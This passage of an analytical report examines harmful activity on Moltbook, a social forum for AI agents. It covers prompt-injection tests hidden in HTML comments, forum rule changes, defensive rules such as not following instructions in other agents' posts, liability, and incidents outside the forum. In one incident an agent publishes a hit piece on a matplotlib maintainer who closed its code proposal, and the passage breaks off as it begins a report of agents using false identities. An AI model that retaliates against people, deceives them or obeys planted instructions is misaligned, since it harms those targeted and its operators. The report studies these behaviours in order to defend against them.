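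Jiang and colleagues also found that busier hours were generally more harmful, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation was the same when they used only the ranking of the hours, so one extreme hour doesn't explain it. However, the forum grew every day, so the busiest hours were also the latest, and by then publicity had attracted spammers. The spammers could explain the correlation even if crowding didn't change how any agent behaved.

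Other counts show similar concentration. In the data of Zerhoudi and colleagues, ten of 30,528 authors wrote 20.5% of the harmful items. Five of those ten have almost the same profile. Between 63% and 65% of what each wrote was harmful, each received 11,000 to 13,000 upvotes, and their comments were about equally repetitive. These five produced 11% of all harmful items, and they may well be one operator's accounts or copies of one program. In Zhang, Mei and colleagues' scan for leaked data and hidden instructions, one account, EmpusaAI, produced 32% of the matches.

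Counting authors as well as posts helps. *When Agents Talk* does this for its 74 types of malicious post and finds that nine types each come from a single account. Author counts are harder to distort by flooding a platform with posts, but an operator who opens hundreds of accounts can still inflate them.

### Test messages

A label describes what a post asks for, but not whether agents obey. To find out, researchers can publish a harmless instruction and watch for the result. The "PINEAPPLE" post described earlier did this. According to Zhang, Mei and colleagues, its author put the instruction in an HTML comment, which a web browser doesn't display but software can still read in the post's text.

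Such a test produces few false alarms, because nobody is likely to write "pineapple" and a username by accident. But an agent could copy the word from an earlier reply. Giving each copy of the post its own random word would help rule this out. A second version with the instruction visible would show whether hiding it makes a difference. Link tests, such as the one by Zenity Labs, can also catch agents that obey without commenting.

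The rate at which agents obey harmless requests is only an upper limit on the rate at which they obey harmful ones, assuming that they refuse harmful requests at least as often. Tests can also inflate counts of attacks, because they look like attacks. In *When Agents Talk*, the malicious posts include a group of 100 posts from 85 accounts, labelled as testing for the theft of API keys. Some of these may have been experiments or warnings by people who did not intend to steal anything.

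### Payment records

When fraud uses crypto, a public ledger can show whether money moved. Anyone can look up a wallet address from a post and check whether payments arrived after the post appeared. Tracing payments further can link wallets that seem unrelated, which is how Somalkar and Regalado connected the BOB token to the server that received payments.

Zerhoudi and colleagues did the first part of this on a large scale. They extracted strings that looked like crypto addresses from posts and comments, then checked which had at least one transaction:

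- Of 12,470 Ethereum addresses, 3,529 (28%) had been used.
- Of 19,664 Solana addresses, 1,169 (6%) had been used.
- Of 230 Bitcoin addresses, 34 (15%) had been used.

These numbers don't measure fraud, because an address may belong to an honest business or a token's program, and some payments in a small random sample happened well before the post. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that the link between forum posts and real transactions appears limited. A scammer who used a new address for each post would be easier to study, because any payment to that address would probably be a response to the post. Even then, the ledger would show the victim's wallet but not whether a person or an agent had approved the payment.

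### What public posts don't reveal

All these datasets consist of public material, so they exclude private messages. In the simulation by Ren and colleagues, the fraudsters asked for money in private chats. A study of public posts would have included their advertisements but not the frauds.

Counts may also miss posts that disappear before the data is collected. *When Agents Talk* collected its data on 12 and 13 February, so it might not include a post that Moltbook had removed in late January. If moderators remove the worst posts first, the estimates will be too low for the behaviour that matters most.

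A classifier can also miss differences in intent. It can give the same label to an agent playing a comic tyrant, an operator trying to build a following and a model that threatened others without being asked.

The largest gap in detection is activity off the platform. If an agent installs a skill that steals its operator's API key, the evidence will be in the logs of the operator's machine or the service where the thief used the key.

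## Which platform rules have reduced it?

Moltbook changed its rules for agents at least six times in its first five weeks, and agents posted or commented less after several of the changes. Zerhoudi and colleagues dated the changes and compared behaviour before and after each one. They measured activity, spam flags and crypto posts but not demands for obedience or fraud, so their results can't show that any rule made agents less coercive or less dishonest.

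### How the comparison works

Moltbook gives agents their rules in three text files: skill.md and heartbeat.md, both described earlier, and rules.md, which sets limits. The Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, saved 41 copies of these files between 30 January and 5 March. Zerhoudi and colleagues found six changes between successive copies and compared the seven days before each with the seven days after.

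| Date in 2026 | Change | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Limit of 100 comments a day, at least 20 seconds apart | No visible effect |
| 5 February | Heartbeat every 30 minutes instead of every few hours | Posts with any comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0% |
| 8 February | Limits on accounts in their first 24 hours | New accounts' first-day actions fell by 88% |
| 14 February | Ban on crypto promotion in the general community | Crypto posts there fell by 83% |
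| 25 February | Puzzle before posting, and looser rules on following | Posts rose by 160%, and the share flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6% |
| About 1 March | New heartbeat checklist | Posts fell by 48% |

The main weakness is the lack of a control group. Every agent got the same files, so the comparison can't separate a rule's effect from that of anything else that happened that week. Agents' activity also varied widely, from as many as 148,897 posts a day on 11 and 12 February to an average of 12,176 a day in the week before 25 February.

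The rule changes also came so close together that five of the six comparisons include a second change. Data collection ended on 9 March, only four days after the last change, a new checklist. The date of that change is uncertain. The study puts it at about 1 March but splits the data at 5 March, the date of the copy in which the checklist first appears. If the earlier date is right, some of the "before" days came after the change.

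### Limits on new accounts

From 8 February, a new account could publish at most three posts, write 20 comments and create one community in its first 24 hours. Newcomers' average number of actions on their first day fell from 32.9 to 4.0.

Almost all of this fall was in comments, which dropped from about 29 per newcomer to 0.4. The rule allowed 20, so it could have had such a large effect only if a few newcomers had written most of the earlier comments. But comments across the whole site also collapsed at about the same time, from 2.2 million on the busiest day of early February to fewer than 10,000 a day on 11 and 12 February. The limits didn't apply to older accounts, so something else probably caused part of the 88%.

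Newcomers' posts fell only slightly, from 3.78 to 3.57 each. That is still above the limit of three, which suggests that Moltbook did not enforce the limit on every account.

A per-account limit also does little to restrain an operator who can open more accounts. New accounts rose from 24,478 in the week before the change to 68,629 in the week after, so the total number of posts newcomers published on their first days rose from about 93,000 to about 245,000.

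### The crypto ban

The change of 14 February was a sentence in skill.md telling agents not to post crypto promotion or financial spam in the general community. Zerhoudi and colleagues call it a filter, though it was only an instruction. Crypto posts in that community fell from 24,055 a day to 4,167.

Other posts fell almost as much. Crypto's share of the community fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, which implies that non-crypto posts dropped 79%, from about 35,300 a day to 7,500. If crypto posts had fallen by the same 79%, there would have been about 5,100 a day. The ban can therefore account for at most about 900 of the nearly 20,000 daily crypto posts that disappeared. Most of the fall seems to reflect the end of the posting surge of 11 and 12 February.

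The ban may have worked more slowly. In the week before 25 February, crypto's share was down to 15.1%, perhaps because agents with an old copy of skill.md needed time to download the new one. But the share then jumped to 53.1% and was still 48.4% in March. Comparing the general community with communities that the ban didn't cover would have helped to separate the ban's effect from the overall decline.

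These percentages are rough, since all of them are below the study's overall figure of 64.1% for token-minting messages alone.

### The puzzle

From 25 February, skill.md included a rule that agents must solve a maths puzzle before a new post becomes publicly visible. Daily posts then rose from 12,176 to 31,629, and the share flagged as spam nearly doubled. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that the puzzle did not reduce spam or crypto posts.

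The study's own data don't quite support that. The share of posts marked as verified fell from 60.3% to 27.6%, while the share still pending rose from 28.7% to 66.8%. The number of verified posts rose 19%, from about 7,300 to 8,700 a day, while the number of all posts rose 160%. If pending posts were hidden, the puzzle kept most of the extra posts from being seen. But the researchers could collect pending posts, so other programs may have been able to read them too.

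The comparison also can't show what effect the puzzle had when Moltbook first introduced it. Most posts were already marked as verified before 25 February, so the site must have been checking posts before skill.md mentioned it.

### The new checklist

The March checklist included the instruction "Do NOT post just because it's been a while." Daily posts fell from 33,868 to 17,616. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the fall directly to this instruction, which is plausible because the old routine gave agents a reason to post at every visit. However, posting had surged in late February and might have fallen anyway. Even after the fall, daily posts were 45% above the average for the week before 25 February.

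### Do limits work better than advice?

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard constraints change what agents do, but soft guidance does not. They argue that an agent ignores "you should" but follows "step 3: do this". In their main example, Moltbook had long advised agents in skill.md to upvote good posts, but few did while voting was missing from the heartbeat checklist.

The six changes don't fit that division well. The study classes the crypto ban and the sentence about posting too often as hard constraints, but both were just text that an agent could ignore. The limit of 100 comments a day sounds much more like a hard constraint, but it had no visible effect. Moltbook can't have enforced its limits consistently, since one account produced 58,995 actions in the 40 days of data. The full allowance of 100 comments and 48 posts a day would have come to only 5,920.

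The March checklist is a better test because it turned two pieces of advice into steps. One step was to upvote whatever the agents enjoyed. The share of comments with an upvote rose from 4.4% to 4.8%, while the share of posts with one fell slightly. The other step, listed as the top priority, was to reply to comments on their own posts. The share of threads in which the post's author took part fell from 13.1% to 12.7%.

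Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest that this second change needed more time. This explanation isn't very convincing, because an agent that downloads the file every half hour would have downloaded it up to 192 times in four days. Many accounts may have been scripts that never read the checklist. A limit that Moltbook's server enforces would affect those accounts too, which is the best argument for hard limits.

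### Why agents' votes did not moderate the forum

Reddit users can push a bad post down the page by downvoting it. Moltbook copied this system, but its agents rarely downvoted harmful accounts. The ten accounts with the most items labelled harmful received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. One of them received 165 of those downvotes, and the other nine received 53 in total.

This doesn't mean that agents admired what the ten accounts wrote, since they mostly didn't vote on it at all. By the study's figures, the accounts produced about 276,000 posts and comments and received roughly one upvote for every three or four. Some of the harmful labels are also doubtful, for the reasons given in the previous section.

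Downvotes are typically 10% to 20% of all votes on Reddit, far more than on Moltbook. One likely reason for the difference is that downvoting wasn't part of the Moltbook agents' routine. Zerhoudi and colleagues add that developers train language models to be agreeable, which would make them less likely to vote against anyone.

Even when agents voted an account down, they kept replying to it, so downvotes couldn't moderate the forum. Posts by accounts with negative karma received an average of 63 comments, well above the norm for the site.

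### Proving that an account is an agent

A reverse CAPTCHA is a puzzle that is easy for software and hard for people. Moltbook's version is a lobster-themed maths problem written in garbled text, with a short time limit. A person can get past it by giving the problem to a language model.

*aCAPTCHA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed five other reverse CAPTCHAs and found that most used tasks a ten-line script can solve, such as decoding text or listing prime numbers. Passing one shows that the visitor is automated, but not that it can reason. ClawHub scanned a skill that sets such challenges and advised users to treat the results as "playful or advisory".

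Xu and colleagues propose a test with several rounds that checks whether a visitor can act, reason and remember. The visitor must read a scenario, work out which web address to contact next and use information from earlier rounds. A simple script fails because it can't reason, and a person fails because the time limit is long enough only for a model. The researchers tried the test on real agents but simulated human thinking speed instead of using human volunteers.

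A person could still let an agent pass the test and then post with its API key. Neither test screens out dishonest agents, because an agent that sells a fraudulent token can solve the puzzle as easily as any other. The only measurement of a reverse CAPTCHA's effect on spam is the unclear comparison from 25 February.

### Tying an agent to a responsible operator

For fraud and threats, it matters more who runs an account than whether it is an agent. Xu and colleagues describe several schemes that could help:

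- Web Bot Auth lets an agent sign its requests cryptographically, so that a website can check which agent or operator sent them.
- Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol builds on it for shopping. Merchants can recognise registered agents, link them to a consumer and control their payments.
- Google's Agent2Agent protocol gives each agent a public card listing its abilities. A website can check which domain published the card, but the abilities are the publisher's own claims.

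Xu and colleagues criticise such schemes because a person or a script can hold the same credentials as an agent. This is much less of a problem for a victim trying to find the operator than for a forum meant only for agents.

Moltbook's own scheme links an agent to an account on X. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 106,916 linked X accounts, all but eight of which controlled just one agent. They also found that 71.1% of the X accounts had neither a profile picture nor a description, and that the median account had no followers. They conclude from the first finding that there were no bot farms, but an operator who made a throwaway X account for each of hundreds of agents would leave the same pattern.

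In *Lessons from Moltbook*, an article for the Institute for Security and Technology, Tran (2026) calculates from the leaked database that there were about 88 agents per person. An X account is free to open, so it is weak proof of who is responsible for an agent. Requiring a deposit or a verified payment method would make false identities more expensive, but it would also exclude some honest operators. The Moltbook studies don't test whether stronger identity checks reduce fraud.

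### Protecting the agent itself

Some defences don't depend on the forum's rules at all, because the operator or the skill registry can apply them.

**Vetting skills.** ClawHub's scan checks a skill's instructions, description and installation steps for warning signs, but doesn't run the skill, so it can miss harmful content that the skill downloads later. Unit 42 also found that attackers had evaded scanners by making a file too large to check. Asking the operator to approve each new skill gives limited protection because, as Tran notes, a hijacked post can steer an agent into requesting "helpful" tools that its operator then authorises. The investigations described earlier counted malicious skills, but didn't measure how many infections the scans prevented.

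**Spending limits.** An agent whose wallet holds $20 can't lose more than $20 from it. The wallet or the payment service has to enforce the limit, because a sentence in the agent's instructions won't stop a thief who has copied the private key. Even a small limit doesn't stop a fraudster from taking a little from each of many agents. Neither Ren and colleagues nor Bansal and colleagues tested a spending limit in the simulations described earlier.

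*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) includes a cautious rule file for Moltbook agents, called SENTINEL. Its last rule is not to follow instructions in other agents' posts. This is sensible, but the model has to apply the rule while reading the text that might mislead it. The file has 14 rules, most of which tell the agent to post less or avoid conflict, so a comparison with agents using other files couldn't isolate the effect of this one.

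Software can separate the two more reliably. One session could read the forum without access to files, API keys or money, and return only a choice from a short list, such as "upvote" or "ignore". A second session would carry out that choice without seeing the post. A malicious post could still get an upvote, but not an API key. However, the agent could no longer act on useful advice from the forum.

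OpenClaw's default setup does little to separate outside instructions from the operator's, since the heartbeat shares a session with the operator's conversation. Moltbook also depends on agents obeying a heartbeat file from its website. An operator who blocked all outside instructions would be safer if that file were hijacked, but would also block Moltbook's request not to post too often. The Moltbook studies have not measured how much strict separation would help.

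### Who is liable?

Moltbook rewrote its terms of service in mid-March, days after Meta announced its purchase of the site. According to Financial Express' *How Meta’s new terms of service for Moltbook*, the site previously had five simple rules and leaned towards holding agents responsible. The new terms give agents no legal standing and make users "solely responsible" for whatever their agents do or fail to do. Metro Libre's *Moltbook actualiza sus condiciones para responsabilizar a los usuarios* adds that users are responsible however little control they had, and whether or not they knew about or intended what the agent did.

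These terms govern the relationship between Moltbook and its users. They let Moltbook suspend an operator and give it a defence if an operator complains. They don't determine whether an operator must compensate a stranger who bought a worthless token.

Legal responsibility for a false post depends mainly on how the post came about. An operator who tells an agent to lie about a token is committing fraud, as if they had typed the lie themselves. If somebody hijacked the agent, the hijacker is the fraudster, and the buyer could at most accuse the operator of carelessness. The hardest case is an agent that makes up a false claim without being asked. Fraud normally requires someone who meant to deceive, so the buyer would probably have to show that the operator was negligent in setting up or supervising the agent.

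Published opinions differ on who is liable for what an agent does. The law firm AMLEGALS argues that an operator is the principal, the person on whose behalf an agent acts, and must answer for what the agent posts. MacCleery (2026), in *Surprise! The One Being Ripped Off by Your AI Agent Is You*, writes that under current US law the answer is "probably no one". The two mostly discuss different victims. AMLEGALS' example is an agent that smears a competitor, while MacCleery's is an agent tricked by a prompt injection into sending away $500 of its own operator's crypto. An operator could well be liable in the first case and have nobody to sue in the second.

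California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The victim must still prove the rest of the case.

Buyers of tokens have less protection than buyers of shares. In February 2025, staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission said that typical meme coins, which people buy mainly as speculation or entertainment, are not securities, so federal securities law doesn't protect their buyers. The staff added that other authorities could still prosecute fraud.

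For harassment and defamation, too, much depends on what the operator knew or should have prevented. MacCleery cites no court ruling on an autonomous agent that harassed someone or promoted a fraudulent token. A relevant Canadian decision from 2024 concerns a simpler system, a chatbot on Air Canada's website that misinformed a passenger about fares. A British Columbia tribunal ordered the airline to compensate the passenger and rejected its argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. That chatbot was answering the airline's own customers, whereas an operator whose agent insults a stranger on a forum could argue that the agent wasn't speaking for them. The victim might also be unable to find out who the operator is.

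## How much of it is directed by people?

Every account on Moltbook exists because a person set it up or wrote a program that did, so in a weak sense people direct all the activity there. How often a person also chose what an account said matters more for judging the threats and scams, but nobody has measured this well.

### Why a post doesn't reveal its author

Moltbook accepts posts from anyone with a valid API key, and a post looks the same whether a model or a person wrote it. Cohney (2026) points out in *What the Moltbook experiment is teaching us about AI* that the commands for posting and voting are intended for agents, but that people can also type them by hand.

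While Moltbook's database was exposed, outsiders could also post through accounts they didn't own. Wiz showed that anyone could edit existing posts by changing a live one. Wiz first contacted Moltbook at 21:48 UTC on 31 January. A first fix hid the API keys within two hours, but visitors could still edit posts until 00:44 the next morning. Any post from those first days may therefore have been written or altered by an outsider.

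One of the exposed records belonged to KingMolt, the self-declared ruler of the forum. The account had 502,223 karma points and 18 followers, which looks more like faked votes than a real following.

Even when an operator uses their own account honestly, they can direct it to very different degrees:

| What the operator does | Who chooses the words | Likely timing of posts |
|---|---|---|
| Types a post and sends it with the agent's API key | The operator | Irregular |
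| Runs a script that posts prepared text | The operator | Regular |
| Tells the agent to post about something now | Both | Irregular |
| Writes a character into SOUL.md | The model, in a role the operator chose | Follows the heartbeat |
| Only installs the Moltbook skill | The model, guided by Moltbook's files | Follows the heartbeat |

Cohney gives the example of an operator who thinks it would be funny if an agent founded a religion. The operator can describe the religion in SOUL.md, and the agent will seem to readers to have invented it.

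### Ning Li's timing test

*The Moltbook Illusion*, by Ning Li of Tsinghua University, tries to detect human involvement from timing alone. An agent that runs on a heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals, while a person will prompt it whenever it suits them. The test has four steps:

1. Collect the forum's posts. Li had 226,938 posts by 55,932 accounts, from the launch to 10 February.
2. Keep the accounts with at least five posts. This left 9,838 accounts, or 17.6%.
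3. List the gaps between each account's successive posts, leaving out any under one second. Comments don't count, because an agent may reply at any time when another account mentions it.
4. Divide the standard deviation of the gaps by their mean. The result is the coefficient of variation (CoV):

$$\mathrm{CoV} = \frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

Suppose one account leaves gaps of 4, 4, 5, 3 and 4 hours between posts, and another leaves gaps of 0.5, 1, 12, 0.5 and 6 hours. Both average one post every four hours. The standard deviation is 0.63 hours for the first account and 4.51 for the second. Dividing each by the four-hour mean gives coefficients of variation (CoVs) of 0.16 and 1.13. Li would call the first account autonomous and the second human-influenced.

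| CoV | Class | Accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Very regular | 584 | 5.9% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | Regular | 926 | 9.4% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Mixed | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| 1.0 to 2.0 | Irregular | 3,722 | 37.8% |
| Above 2.0 | Very irregular | 1,665 | 16.9% |

By this measure, 15.3% of the accounts that posted often enough to be tested were autonomous and 54.8% were human-influenced. The tested accounts were only 9.6% of all those that posted, so the 54.8% figure does not describe the whole forum, although it is often taken to.

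The results also changed substantially within days. The first version of *The Moltbook Illusion*, dated 7 February, included accounts with three posts and covered a shorter period. It classified 26.5% of accounts as autonomous and 36.8% as human-influenced.

In the first version, accounts with irregular timing were more likely to use promotional language and to have owners with no followers on X. Li argued that random variation in timing would not produce these links. In the version of 12 February, timing is no longer significantly related to either the content or the owner. Li now says that timing, content and owner capture different aspects of human involvement. That may be so, but by Li's earlier argument, the lack of significant links is what random variation would produce.

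### What irregular timing can mean

An agent doesn't have to post at every heartbeat. Suppose it posts with the same probability p each time, whatever it did before. The CoV of its gaps is then:

$$\mathrm{CoV} = \sqrt{1-p}$$

The agent must post at more than three quarters of its heartbeats to have a CoV below 0.5. An agent that posts at a quarter of its heartbeats has a CoV of 0.87 and lands in the mixed class, although nobody is prompting it. If it posts more when the feed is busy, its posts cluster and the CoV can rise above 1.

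Moltbook also cut the heartbeat interval to 30 minutes on 5 February, in the middle of the study, but Li assumes an interval of four hours or more. An agent that posted at every heartbeat, with ten gaps of four hours followed by 40 of half an hour, would have a CoV of 1.17 and count as human-influenced. The accounts that Li classes as autonomous posted a median of 11.3 times a day, nearly twice the six posts that a four-hour heartbeat allows, so many of them must have been running on a faster timer.

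Other automated systems can also act at irregular intervals. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) measured the timing of requests that AI agents sent to websites. The gaps between requests varied widely for ChatGPT and for Microsoft's agent framework, AutoGen, but were consistent for Claude. The paper attributes such differences mainly to how each system is designed. On Moltbook, Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 most active long-lasting accounts posted irregularly, even though accounts that busy are almost certainly automated.

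The test can just as easily class a human-directed account as autonomous, because a script that posts its operator's words every hour is perfectly regular. Of 156 posts about minting the CLAW token, 64% came from accounts that Li classes as autonomous, though posts of that kind can be made without a language model. The test can show that something disrupted an account's posting schedule, but it can't show who decided what the account would say.

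### The shutdown

Li's main evidence for the test is a natural experiment. After the security breach, Moltbook went offline for 44 hours, according to the paper, and reset every API key, so operators had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% of all accounts. Li concludes that human-operated accounts returned first and that the timing classes are therefore meaningful.

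The outage could have produced much of this difference by itself. An account with eight gaps of four hours and one 44-hour gap caused by the shutdown has a CoV of 1.49, so it is classified as human-influenced even though it is otherwise perfectly regular. Accounts that never returned after the shutdown, or joined later, have no such gap. The paper describes removing gaps under a second but not removing the outage.

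The comparison figure of 36.9% is also out of date. It is consistent with the classes in the first version of the paper, but the newer version classes 54.8% of accounts as irregular. The 87.7% figure is unchanged from the first version, although the method of classifying accounts has changed.

Elsewhere, the paper gives the opposite account of who returned first. It reports that the autonomous share rose from 9.2% before the shutdown to 47.9% on 3–6 February, and attributes this to heartbeat-driven agents resuming before people did because they needed no manual reconnection. The two explanations can't both be right. Accounts may simply have looked more regular because the second period began after the outage and so left out the long gap.

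Even the length of the shutdown is unclear. The stated times, 17:35 UTC on 31 January and 13:25 on 3 February, are 68 hours apart. Starting a day later would give 44 hours. Either way, the site would have been offline for all of 2 February. At least some accounts could evidently still post that day, since Li counts 101 comments from just four accounts and *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) quotes a post from the same date.

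### Who started the famous stories?

Li traced six topics that had made headlines. For each one, he found the earliest post or comment with certain keywords, checked the author's timing, and compared how common the topic was before and after the shutdown.

| Topic | Timing of the first author | Fall in share after the shutdown | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | People |
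| Crustafarianism, a lobster-themed religion | Irregular | 2.9-fold | People |
| Crypto promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | People |
| Hostility to humans | Mixed | 7.2-fold | People |
| Talk of "my human" | Unknown | 3.9-fold | Suggested by Moltbook |
| Secret languages | Unknown | 1.6-fold | Unclear |

The paper stresses that none of the six began with a clearly autonomous account. But only four of the six starting accounts had posted enough to classify, and 84.7% of all classified accounts were outside the autonomous group. Four classified accounts picked at random would include no autonomous one about 51% of the time, so the result is unsurprising.

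The drops in share are also hard to interpret. Li takes the drop in anti-human posts as compelling evidence that people were behind them. He attributes the drop in "my human" posts to a disruption of the suggestions in Moltbook's skill file, which encouraged agents to share how they had helped their human. He therefore treats the same kind of drop as evidence of human involvement in one case and of automation in the other. All six topics became less common, which could mean only that the forum's mix of posts had changed.

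The first use of a keyword does not identify the author of a famous post. For example, the earliest post to mention "consciousness" was about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI.

The evidence of human involvement is stronger for some of the screenshots that circulated on other social networks. According to Li, Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of them came from people's marketing accounts or showed posts that didn't exist on Moltbook. Stewart told Fortune (2026) that the forum's content was probably a mix of human writing, AI writing, and AI writing on topics people had chosen.

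### The four busiest commenters

The evidence for human direction is stronger for EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone, the accounts whose closely timed comments suggested a shared operator. Nearly all (99.8%) of their comments with usable timestamps came on 5 February. Afterwards their share of comments fell from about a third to 0.5%.

Li found that the accounts' comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts, which he considers evidence against a single operator. But one person could produce that variety by using several prompts.

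The four accounts' share of all comments on the forum may have been much smaller than their 32.4% share in Li's data up to 5 February. Agents had posted 3.86 million comments by 10 February, and Li collected 11.6% of them. The four accounts' 131,399 comments would be 3.4% of the 3.86 million.

Li treats machine-like timing as evidence of human manipulation for these accounts, but as evidence of autonomy in his test of posts. Either can be true, because regular timing only shows that software did the posting, and the software may have been carrying out a model's choices or a person's.

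### Owners, daily rhythms and instructed villains

Wiz counted about 17,000 owners behind 1.5 million agents and concluded that Moltbook was largely people operating fleets of bots. But most of those agents never posted. The first version of *The Moltbook Illusion* covered 22,020 active agents and identified 18,651 X accounts as owners, or about 1.2 agents per account, though one person can hold several X accounts.

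Someone who runs dozens of active agents is less likely to write each post by hand than someone who runs one, so having many agents isn't evidence of close control either.

Agents' activity also follows human working hours. Zhang, Mei and colleagues found that activity peaked during the business day in North America and Europe, and inferred that people run most agents interactively instead of leaving them to work in the background. In Price and colleagues' data, the six busiest hours of the day contained 54.8% of posts, compared with 25% if posts were spread evenly.

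This rhythm has other explanations. OpenClaw runs on the operator's own machine, so an agent on a laptop stops when its owner closes the lid for the night. Price and colleagues also found that the median account's first and last recorded actions were only 2.48 minutes apart. That short session probably came just after somebody had set the account up. The rhythm is therefore good evidence of when people start agents, but much weaker evidence that they write the posts.

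Simula makes a more direct claim about the most prolific manipulators in its data, which included accounts called "AdolfHitler" and "TheHackerMan". Its researcher Michael Riegler says the agents "were instructed to have this behaviour". This is plausible, especially for TheHackerMan, given its part in the Hackerclaw floods. However, Simula doesn't explain how its researchers know this, and the public data they collected would not normally include an account's instructions.

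### Three views of where the behaviour came from

Some observers think Moltbook was mostly people performing. MIT Technology Review called even the bot-written posts "more puppetry than autonomy", in a passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026). Cobus Greyling of Kore.ai, which develops agents for businesses, says in the same article that nothing happens there "without explicit human direction". On this view, a person creates the account, gives it a character and decides what it is for, and the model only writes the posts. A threat from such an account would then reflect its operator's sense of humour or business plan rather than any goal of the model's own.

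This is probably right about many of the most famous posts and the loudest accounts. Cohney also thinks people were behind the most viral posts, but finds the quieter activity "a little more organic". The word "explicit" is too strong, because an agent on a heartbeat chooses what to answer without asking its operator, who may never read the reply. People also can't have typed everything. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) found one account that published 6,384 posts in 15 days, or about 426 a day. Such volumes are consistent with substantial automation, according to the study, though it didn't verify that the accounts were agents.

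A second view is that people wrote the instructions but didn't control how they spread. *When Agents Talk* calls this "delegated agency". Operators configure their agents separately, the ranking determines which posts the agents see, and the agents respond to one another, so the result can be something no operator planned. The best field example is Zenity Labs' experiment, in which the researchers made up the "agent mesh" and other agents then posted their own versions of it. As far as anyone knows, nobody had told those agents to.

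It is less clear how often this happens. Li found that, on average, 91% of the content on his six topics was in new posts and only 9% in replies, and concluded that people were broadcasting it. But an agent can also spread an idea by picking it up from the feed and starting its own post about it. Li estimates that human influence halves with every 0.58 steps down a reply chain, but he measured the length of posts, and a short reply can still pass on the idea it is answering. Posts by irregular accounts averaged 119 words, replies to them 65, and replies to those 16.

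*When Agents Talk* takes the third view, that an attack's origin makes no difference to its victim. Defenders would waste time trying to establish who wrote a post before blocking it, and a filter that trusted posts by "real" agents would be easy to fool. This is the most useful of the three views for anyone protecting an agent.

How to stop the attacks at their source depends on whether people directed them. If a few operators ordered most of the threats and scams, removing those operators would end most of the problem. If models produce threats when asked only to take part, other operators' agents may do the same, and the models themselves need to change. Researchers can't tell from public posts which is true. Price and colleagues reach the same conclusion about early trends such as Crustafarianism and make no claims about who or what was behind them. Li proposes a controlled experiment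 in which researchers know which agents people are prompting. The other option is to read an agent's logs, as investigators have done for some incidents outside Moltbook.

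## What have agents done that nobody asked for?

The agents' instructions are on record for a few incidents outside Moltbook. In three of these, all from 2026, agents attacked a person's reputation, deceived people or broke into a company's systems, apparently without being told to. The record in the first case comes from an anonymous operator, and in the other two investigators read the agents' logs.

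### An attack on a software maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. Maintainers decide which code changes from outsiders go into a project. Coding agents had been submitting many poor changes, so matplotlib began requiring that any new code involve a person who understands the change. Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) quotes Shambaugh's explanation of the rule.

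In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement in response to an issue that, according to Willison, the project had labelled as a good first task. Shambaugh closed the proposal under the rule. The agent replied with a link to a post of about 1,100 words on its own blog that accused him of discrimination and hypocrisy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer*. The agent later published an apology.

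The operator then came forward anonymously with a statement, which Shambaugh published in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The agent's task was to find and fix bugs in open-source scientific software and propose the fixes. The operator had also told it to blog often about its work and its dealings on GitHub, so the blog wasn't the agent's idea. Day to day, the operator sent messages of five to ten words. When the agent mentioned a comment on one of its proposals, the operator usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me".

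The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication. One line of the statement, "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", is literally an admission, but the operator probably left out a "not", since the line stands between two denials. The operator says that after the agent reported the angry reactions, the only guidance it received was "you should act more professional". The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer* notes that the operator apologised but left it unclear why the agent kept running for six more days.

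The statement included the agent's persona file, SOUL.md, which described the agent as a "scientific programming God". The file contained instructions to have strong opinions, to push back and not to let people or other AI bully the agent. The section headed "The Only Real Rule" contained instructions not to be an asshole and not to leak private information, and described everything else as fair game.

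Nothing in the file mentions attacking anyone, and the post arguably broke the file's one rule. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file is, since it contains none of the tricks people use to get past a model's safety training. Still, plenty in it would have encouraged an agent that saw a refusal as bullying.

The agent may have written some of that encouragement itself. OpenClaw's default SOUL.md invites the agent to revise it, and the operator doesn't know when the lines about championing free speech and not standing down appeared. The agent also spent time on Moltbook early on. Earlier versions of the file could show whether the agent wrote those lines, but nobody has published them.

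Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed the attack, and a 5% chance that a person wrote the post or prompted it by hand in a chat. His best evidence is that the agent researched him and published long posts back to back, faster than a person could have written them. The posts also contained the kind of factual errors that models make. In an earlier post on The Shamblog, he used GitHub records to show that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and that the attack appeared eight hours into that period.

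This makes a human author unlikely, but it is weak evidence on whether the operator gave an order. The operator could have sent one at any time, and could have invented both the statement and the file. Someone created a RATHBUN token within two hours of the story going viral. The token could have been a motive for staging the story, though Shambaugh suspects opportunistic strangers created it. His 75% estimate is reasonable, but it depends a good deal on the word of the operator, who has the most to gain from denying involvement.

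### False identities in a government test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests what advanced models can do, including how well they carry out cyberattacks. From 25 to 28 July 2026, some of the agents it was testing acted against real people and organisations on the live internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

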